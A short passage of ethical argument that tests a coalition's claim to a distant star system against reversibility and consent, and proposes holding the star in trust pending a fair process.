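Claiming a distant star system is a hard case. The claim passes the first question, because the coalition could leave the star untouched and give it up later. It fails the second, because people who can't launch probes, and people not yet born, never agreed to it. The coalition could repair part of that failure by publicly declaring that it holds the star in trust and binding itself to hand the star over if a fair process awards it to someone else. A coalition that won't make that promise has already decided who should own the star.
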